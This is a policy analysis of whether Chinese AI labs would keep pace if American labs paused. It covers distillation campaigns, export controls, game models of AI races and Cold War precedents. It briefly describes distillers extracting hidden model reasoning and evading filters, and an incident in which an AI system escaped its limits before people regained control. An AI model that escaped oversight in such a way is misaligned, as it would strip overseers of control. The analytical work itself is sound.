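1. It opens accounts with the American company, or buys access through a reseller abroad.
2. It sends a huge number of prompts about the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty software.
3. It records the answers, and as much of the reasoning behind them as it can see.
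4. It throws away the bad answers. If the answer is a program, the company can run it to see whether it works.
5. It trains its own model to reproduce the good answers, much as models learn to reproduce text from the internet.
6. It improves the result with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked.

Distillation is attractive because the American company has already done the hardest part. A laboratory at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it relies on reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of trial and error. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now devote more than half their computing resources to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A laboratory that distils their models gets the results of the successful attempts without having to run the failed ones.

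DeepSeek showed how much a small model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But the small model was far weaker than the one it learned from. A Chinese model that is already close to the American frontier has less to learn from American models, so an estimate based on this experiment may exaggerate the benefit.

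Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered this a breach of their terms of service, and therefore a breach of contract.

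US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that covert distillation on an industrial scale could amount to theft and lead to sanctions. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft, but they promised nothing specific. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise criticises American companies for presenting a widely accepted technique as a threat to national security.

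### The campaigns that American companies reported

Early in 2026 all three companies published evidence of Chinese distillation. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on programming.

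In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, which mainly targeted software engineering and other long tasks. The total is more than 200 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although many of the messages were probably useless for training.

These figures come from Anthropic, which is an interested party. It decided which accounts to count as distillers, it competes with the companies it accused, and it wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. The apparent elevenfold rise since February may also be partly due to better detection.

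There is independent evidence that distillation of American models is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Some companies sell software that automates it. But most of these documents are about small, cheap models for uses such as manufacturing, so they are little evidence of how DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its best models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes papers on copying step-by-step reasoning, and a few on how to avoid being caught.

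### Trying to stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. They also closed a loophole, discovered in August, that had let Chinese companies see the reasoning. Anthropic has begun charging for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 per cent. Both companies are again judging their own work, and Anthropic presumably can't count messages from distillers it hasn't noticed. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million of the 180 million messages, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used in its experiment. The measures may also cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

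Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards". One way is to guess the missing reasoning. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions.

A model's programming skill is harder to protect from copying than its mathematical skill. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, it is almost useless for training another model without the working. But customers can see a programming assistant's edits and tests, so a Chinese company can save them and train on the ones that produced a working program. This matters for safety because a model that programs well can help build its successor or attack other people's computers.

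ChinaTalk says that programming is also where China has copied the most and come closest to the American frontier. But Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, says that the American advantage in coding agents is large and does not seem to be shrinking. Both could be right, since they may be judging different abilities. Kimi K3's success on Arena shows that people liked its code, but it doesn't show that the model could work unsupervised on a large project for hours.

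### Ideas, second-hand data and theft

No filter can stop a Chinese laboratory from learning that something is possible. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, it kept most of the method secret, but several other laboratories soon built their own reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also spread what they know when they gossip and change jobs.

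A follower can save money by waiting. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for the newest training data and for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. Suppliers often sell the same material months later for much less. In ChinaTalk's example, a company that waits and pays a tenth of the price gets the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

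Theft is the hardest channel to measure because successful thieves keep it secret. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The AI Futures Project assumed more serious thefts in its earlier scenario, in which China steals both American methods and finished models. The project still expected China to remain three to six months behind through 2028 because, as its *Why America Wins* puts it, "it all comes down to compute".

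An American slowdown would affect these channels at different speeds. Chinese laboratories would run out of new models to distil as soon as American companies stopped releasing them. The data market would disappear more gradually, once the leading companies stopped ordering new data. Chinese researchers could keep working through published ideas for years.

### American chips in Chinese hands

Chinese laboratories also depend on American hardware. By the end of 2027 American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies get them in several ways:

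- **Buying.** In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, although Beijing told its AI companies to hold off. During the year they bought more than a million graphics cards meant for games and design, which fall just under the legal limits.
- **Smuggling.** One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, sometimes by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
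- **Renting.** This is the largest source. Tencent has a contract for chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore.

In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives full of training data. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia and planned to fly home with the finished model.

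Although the H200 dates from 2024, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful known AI clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia chips of its generation at the end of 2025, according to IFP. Beijing therefore gave up something valuable when it discouraged its companies from buying H200s.

### Do export controls slow China down?

People who want to pace AI favour export controls because the controls can slow a rival without its consent. Export controls clearly have some effect. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. According to Tom's Hardware, after Washington tightened the rules on renting computing power in late 2026, data centres in the region had idle chips, and Zhipu reportedly postponed new models because it could not get enough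 of it.

The effect of export controls is smaller than the sixteenfold gap suggests, because American companies also have far more money. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress about Chinese AI in April 2026, blamed both export controls and limited capital for the shortage. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, so a company with a fixed budget can buy only five-eighths as much. At IFP's rate, that sets the company back a little over two months, compared with 13 months for the whole gap. This estimate leaves out companies that cannot get the chips at any price, so the true effect is probably larger.

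Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly on Beijing's instructions, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek is also moving its software away from Nvidia's. Every developer that adopts Huawei's chips helps Huawei find faults in them and gives it a reason to expand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to keep Chinese developers on American technology by selling them more of it, and Nvidia would profit from those sales.

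China's chip industry is still growing from a low base. In July 2025 Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* acknowledged that Chinese chips were catching up on paper, but expected developers to keep preferring Western ones for training for at least a few years. Export controls on chipmaking machines made mass production expensive, and the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. DeepSeek may have relied on Western chips even for V4. American officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and the company has not said which chips it used.

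Over the next year or two, export controls probably hurt China more than they help it. Over ten years that could change, because China would be much harder to slow down if it had its own chip industry. This matters little to a government planning a short pause, but one hoping for a long pause has to take it into account.

### What Chinese laboratories have invented themselves

Some specialists think that people greatly overstate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by an AI researcher, accepts that training on a frontier model's output gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. Chan also thinks that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

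Chinese companies have produced important ideas. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs much less memory to run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that China leads the world in research on making models more efficient. American pressure may have contributed to this lead. According to CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, the shortage of chips probably forced DeepSeek to find savings that companies with plenty of chips did not need.

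China's steady lag behind American models is weaker evidence about whether its laboratories depend on American progress than either side supposes. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models stay a few months behind because it takes that long to distil an American model and release a copy. But a laboratory that copied nothing would also stay a steady distance behind if it always had the same fraction of the leaders' compute.

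Most of the Chinese laboratories' inventions help to build cheaper versions of things that Americans have already shown to be possible. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had not come out in 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China "will forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but he also said that copying Claude could at best close the gap and would make it difficult to get ahead.

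### A follower with nobody ahead

If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would keep their engineers, their efficient methods and whatever chips they could still get. They could also go on copying existing American models while these remained available. After that, they would have to do the trial and error themselves, with a sixteenth of the compute, and choose between research directions without knowing which one works. Chinese laboratories have little experience of this, though ByteDance seems to want to gain it.

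This makes it very unlikely that Chinese laboratories would keep up their present speed if the Americans stopped, as Bessent's argument assumes they would. But IFP's estimate does not show how much they would slow down. Even if distillation closes half of the gap that the shortage of chips would otherwise cause, it would not necessarily supply half of their speed. A laboratory that copied nothing and had a sixteenth of the leaders' compute would be 13 months behind, but it would advance as fast as they do if its compute grew at the same rate. Once the Americans had stopped, the pace would therefore depend largely on how quickly China could add chips and how much its laboratories could discover alone. The catch-up formula requires the share of their speed that comes from following the Americans, which nobody has measured.

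In the autumn of 2026, American companies made distillation much harder at about the same time as Washington made chips harder to rent. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which measure was responsible. Comparing ByteDance with its rivals could help to separate the two effects. If ByteDance obeys its founder's ban on distillation, it will still suffer from the chip shortage but lose nothing when Anthropic blocks distillers. Its rivals should then fall behind it if they depended on copying.

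## When stopping pays a rival: what the game models show

Chinese laboratories would probably slow down if American ones stopped, but Beijing would stop them only if it preferred to. Several researchers have built small mathematical models to find out when a self-interested rival would prefer to stop. In these models, each side has a few options and picks the one that serves it best, given what the other does. An outcome is stable if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only stable outcome, but most of the newer models have other stable outcomes as well.

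### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which later researchers have built on, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. Enmity between the teams runs from 0, when nobody minds who wins, to 1, when a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

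If all the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team wins, but it can't be too careful, or the runner-up will cut its own precautions and overtake. If the leader's caution is *s*, the runner-up can win by being less careful by the size of the lead, for a payoff of *s* minus the lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − enmity). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than the lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can set its caution no higher than 0.2 without being overtaken, and so runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

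The teams are generally safer when they know less about their own and each other's skill, an effect Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". When two teams are bitter enemies and skill can be anything from 0 to 2, so that it matters more than cutting corners, the paper's formulas give zero risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's skill. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own skill, 42 per cent if both know everything, and 67 per cent with five fully informed teams. There is an exception when enmity is low and skill matters less. If enmity and the range of skill are both halved, the risk is 56 per cent for two teams that know only their own skill and 42 per cent for two that know everything, though complete ignorance is still the safest.

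America and China know a good deal about each other's AI, so by this reasoning each new report that China is only months behind gives American laboratories a reason to hurry. Inspections would not necessarily be harmful, because inspectors need to find out whether a rival is training a model, not how good its researchers are.

Ignorance also creates risks that the model leaves out. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments might each go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

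### A game of trust

Some researchers doubt that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by starting from the premises of people who want to race. They argue that the race is worth winning only if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power and would arrive too suddenly for the rival to keep up. But an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army, and sudden progress would leave very little time to learn how to control it. The rival would also have good reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

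If both governments understand this, they are in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so both stopping and both racing are stable. In their example, which uses numbers chosen to fit this description, each side gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side it leaves behind gets 0.

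These payoffs determine how much a government must trust the other side before stopping makes sense. If the other side stops with probability *q*, stopping is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so stopping is better once *q* is above about 11 per cent. If a joint halt were worth only 3, *q* would have to be above 50 per cent. The worse a race looks compared with a joint halt, the less sure each side has to be that the other will stop. However, the 10 is only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman did not estimate it.

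They also give an example of a state that knowingly risks human extinction. Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't, which would end in either Chinese domination or loss of control. Washington considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement could change this decision by making China less likely to build. If inspections cut the chance of China building to below 10 per cent, Washington would be safer stopping.

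Katzke and Futerman rely on inspections because they doubt that any promise can bind a state when its survival is at stake. But inspections can also expose military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work they use, think is the main reason arms control is so rare. A treaty is easiest to reach when inspectors can readily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when armies and economies do not yet depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would meet both conditions, because nobody uses it yet and building it would take the largest data centres. They may be too hopeful about telling the uses apart, because it is hard to see what a chip is doing. Telling them apart would be harder still if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites.

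### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) shows when a prisoner's dilemma turns into a game of trust. Two countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one of them hurries, the steady country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either country hurries, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

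A country that hurries while its rival doesn't raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. If coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*, hurrying gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the harm from the danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, two steady countries have no reason to speed up. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, hurrying gains 0.25 × 8, or 2, so both countries can hold back if they judge the harm to be greater than 2.

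However large *c* is, neither country gains by holding back alone. Once its rival hurries, both countries bear *c* anyway, and the one that holds back only lowers its own chance of coming first.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can then threaten to race for good if the other speeds up. If *c* is lowered to 1 and the other numbers stay the same, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If each country also earns 1 per round when both are steady, 0.8 when both race and 1.2 when it races alone, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50 per cent. Above that, AGI would probably arrive before the punishment had hurt much. Two rivals would therefore find it easier to agree on restraint while AGI still seemed some way off.

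### Lead, prize, disaster and luck

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that treats the leader and the follower differently. It is a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

- **The lead** is how far the leader's capability is ahead of the follower's.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
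- **The cost of lost control, *C*,** is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- **Uncertainty** is how much luck affects who wins.

With *W* set to 1, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. A government with a *C* of 3 would be equally happy to lose for certain or to accept a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 75 per cent chance of winning. With a *C* of 2 it would accept up to a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe, and with a *C* of 5 up to 17 per cent.

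If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−lead/uncertainty))

where e is about 2.718. A side that races has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, but skipping precautions puts it 0.15 further forward. A side that pauses causes no catastrophe.

Suppose the lead and the uncertainty are both 0.1. If both sides pause, the leader wins 73.1 per cent of the time and the follower 26.9 per cent. If only the follower races, it turns its deficit of 0.1 into an advantage of 0.05, and its chance of winning rises to 62.2 per cent. Its choice is between

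pausing: 0.269

racing: 0.622 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

These are equal when *C* is about 2.8. If *C* is 2, racing is worth 0.34 and the follower races. If *C* is 3, racing is worth 0.25 and the follower pauses. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the same threshold and three others:

| Who pauses, and when | *C* needed with a lead of 0.1 | *C* needed with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 0.4 | Any |
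| Leader, even if the follower races | 4.3 | Any |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Follower, even if the leader races | 13.4 | 17.8 |

With a lead of 0.1 and a *C* of 2, both sides race. The leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower would take advantage of the leader's pause. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption.

When *C* is 3, both pausing and both racing are stable, which they call Trust. The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

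| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| **Leader races** | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

Both sides do much better if they both pause than if they both race. But a leader that pauses while the follower races scores only 0.10, so before pausing it needs some assurance that the follower will pause too.

When *C* is 5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. This outcome, called Safe Harmony, requires no treaty or promise from either side.

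The fourth outcome, Subversion, is roughly what people hope for when they think the leader can slow down alone. It appears with a lead of 0.3 and a *C* of 2. The follower usually can't make up the lead by skipping precautions, so a leader that pauses still wins 82 per cent of the time. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning but makes its own AI completely safe. That is worthwhile even if *C* is zero, because the leader would lose the prize in a catastrophe anyway. The follower races because this raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

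A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing to join. A follower that is far behind gains little from a joint pause, because the leader will almost certainly win the race. If the two were level, each would join the other in a pause once *C* was above 1.6.

A smaller prize makes both sides more willing to pause. With a lead of 0.1, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 turns the race into a game of trust when *C* is 2, and turns the game of trust into a joint pause when *C* is 3. With a lead of 0.3 and a *C* of 2, halving *W* is enough to make the follower join the pause. A leader that wants its rival to pause too could therefore promise to share the benefits of its AI, if it could make the promise credible.

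Making the outcome depend more on luck has a similar effect. With a lead of 0.1 and a *C* of 2, doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 turns the race directly into a joint pause, because cutting corners then improves a side's chances less.

### A pause that somebody can still win

In this model, even if both sides pause, one still builds superintelligence, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 has a 73 per cent chance of being that side. "Pausing" here is therefore closer to building slowly and carefully than to stopping, and the RAND model's steady pace is not a halt either.

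*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, models a real halt, in which neither side builds anything. If one side builds alone, it wins unless it loses control, which would be a catastrophe. Both sides prefer to keep the halt if the chance of catastrophe is high enough. If catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, the chance must be above 50 per cent. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent.

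The fear of losing makes no difference to these figures, because a government cannot lose to a rival that keeps to the halt. This fear matters only when the government doubts that its rival has stopped.

Roussel's scale can express the same idea if a world without superintelligence is given a value between losing and winning. A side that breaks the halt gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A side that values the present world at 0.5 therefore keeps the halt if *C* is above 2.3, while one that values it at only 0.2 keeps the halt if *C* is above 4.3. This makes a government harder to bring into a halt if it is unhappy in second place, or under chip controls that it expects to get worse.

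A real halt changes the result most for a side that stops alone. In Roussel's model, pausing alone can be worthwhile for the leader because it might still win, and its AI would then be safe. In a real halt, the leader would certainly lose, and the follower's AI would be as dangerous as before. If both sides choose at the same moment, no value of *C* makes stopping alone worthwhile unless whoever builds AI is certain to cause a catastrophe. Safe Harmony and Subversion disappear, leaving only a race or a game of trust. The case for slowing down alone therefore applies to measures that leave the leader able to finish first, such as a moderate cap on compute, but not to a full halt with no end date.

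The post assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, as do Roussel and colleagues. In the comments, the post's author accepts one important exception to its conclusion. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe after the race, every extra builder would add to the danger, and stopping unilaterally would do some good.

### Who moves first

The states in Roussel's model choose once, at the same time. Real governments can watch each other, and this helps in the game of trust. Suppose *C* is 3 and the leader pauses first, in view of the follower. The follower then does slightly better by pausing (0.27) than by racing (0.25). Since the leader can predict this, it should pause first, and both then pause without needing an agreement. If *C* is 2, the follower races instead, so pausing first is a mistake for the leader.

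Going first also works for a real halt if the follower places a high enough value on the world as it is. But at a *C* of 3 the follower's preference is so slight that a leader could easily misjudge it, so a leader that goes first should be able to start again quickly.

The models give conflicting results when the game goes on for years. In the RAND model, repetition helps because each side can punish the other later. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, found that repetition made the rivalry worse. In its model the rivals can sabotage each other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes them more hostile still. They have reason to cooperate only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The two results suggest that repetition helps rivals whose main threat is to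 speed up, but may hurt those who mainly threaten to attack.

Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game each side would pause until another month of safety work was worth less than getting ahead. Gan's agreement game also had an end date, though for a different reason. In both cases, the two sides would benefit from agreeing in advance how to restart.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

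Roussel's model assumes that both sides have the same *C*, but Washington and Beijing may not. With a lead of 0.1, the leader needs a *C* of only 0.4 to join a pause, while the follower needs 2.8. If the leader's *C* is 2 and the follower's is 5, they are in a game of trust and could reach an agreement. If the leader's is 5 and the follower's is 2, the leader pauses alone and the follower races. An agreement therefore depends mostly on how much the follower fears a catastrophe, so American negotiators have a strong reason to care what Chinese leaders believe about loss of control.

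Each government has to guess the other's *C* from speeches and behaviour, and a government that wants concessions may pretend to be less worried than it is.

A government's *C* also leaves out disagreements inside the country. Roussel and colleagues mention America's four-year presidential elections, which can make a short-term gain more attractive to a governing party than to the country. Companies have their own incentives too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. That is a reason for governments to restrain companies by law instead of relying on self-interest to stop them.

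### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice from that range, but respondents were not asked how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, which is what the figure represents in the model.

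The same 15 per cent also determines how much speed a side gains by racing, so changing it has two effects at once. With a lead of 0.1, *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the formulas give:

| Risk when racing | *C* = 2 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| 15% | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 30% | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |

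At a 30 per cent risk, racing is so dangerous that the follower will join a pausing leader at a much lower *C*. But racing also makes a side so much faster that the leader won't pause alone unless *C* is above 11. If the risk rose to 30 per cent but racing gave no more speed than before, both sides would pause at a *C* of 2. The result therefore depends on how much speed a laboratory gains by cutting corners, which nobody has measured.

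The model also assumes that a side that pauses and still wins faces no risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 5 per cent, the follower would join a pausing leader only if *C* were above 4.4, up from 2.8. Safety research that lowered this risk would therefore make a joint pause easier to reach.

### What would change a government's mind

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite polls, such as one in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and open letters signed by leading researchers. They also cite government action in 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley summit in Britain and the new safety institutes.

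This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of it concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas *C* measures how bad one would be compared with winning. In the model, a higher likelihood would change the 15 per cent figure instead, with mixed effects. The political evidence is also out of date, since Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

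An accident would raise *C* if it showed leaders that they could not contain the damage or keep it away from themselves. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an AI system could escape its limits, but people regained control and the damage was small, so it probably changed estimates of how likely a loss of control is more than estimates of how bad one would be.

*C* is measured against the value of winning, so it can also fall because a leader values winning more, even if they fear catastrophe as much as before. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost for ever. A leader who believed that would accept a much larger risk of catastrophe to get it soon.

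## What happened when one rival held back first

A leader that pauses first may persuade its rival to pause too, or may be overtaken, and the game models allow for both outcomes. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each acted first at least twice, stopping nuclear tests or giving up weapons before the other side had promised anything. These cases are too few for statistical analysis, but historians know a good deal about why each government responded as it did.

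### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958

By 1958 people all over the world were afraid of fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere since 1953, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced it would unilaterally stop testing. It gave up little at first, since it had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one.

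The Americans went ahead with their own nuclear tests, but President Eisenhower had wanted to improve his country's image for years. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he had told his National Security Council in 1954. Before stopping the tests, he wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

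On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries then rushed through more tests before talks began on 31 October. The Soviet Union had held back alone for about six months and got a joint moratorium in return.

That moratorium lasted almost three years, although nobody built the control posts. The negotiators could not agree on who would staff them or how many inspections to allow. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government may refuse inspection to hide weakness rather than cheating, and China, which is short of chips, might keep inspectors out for the same reason.

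Both governments were under pressure from their own armed forces to resume testing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, this question dominated discussion of arms control at the start of Kennedy's presidency. Khrushchev resumed first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. He broke no treaty, and Eisenhower had already declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume. But a long series of tests takes months to prepare, and the Soviet Union had prepared in secret.

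The White House said the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing left America "under the necessity of deciding what its own national interests require" (Kennedy, in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*). Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Their laboratories had kept designing weapons throughout the moratorium, much as AI companies would keep adding chips during a pause.

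In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect tests without sending inspectors. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, just as a 25-year American programme had begun to produce results, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile and kept only its defensive research. Nixon asked for nothing in return. He did not need concessions because America had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his advisers did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap way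 of killing large numbers of people.

The Soviet Union seemed to follow. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. The Soviet leadership had also approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

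The expanded programme had 40 to 50 sites, some under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Seven or eight standby factories could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

Nixon's decision probably did not cause the expansion. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists, generals and defence officials. The new techniques of molecular genetics gave that group something to work on regardless of what the Americans did.

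American intelligence may have made things worse, though. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that America still had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

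It is uncertain whether Moscow believed the story. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that a history co-written by Leitenberg suggests the deception may have encouraged the Soviet effort. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet leadership papers he had seen never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1971. Even so, it is foolish for a government to give up a weapon and then tell its rival that it still has it.

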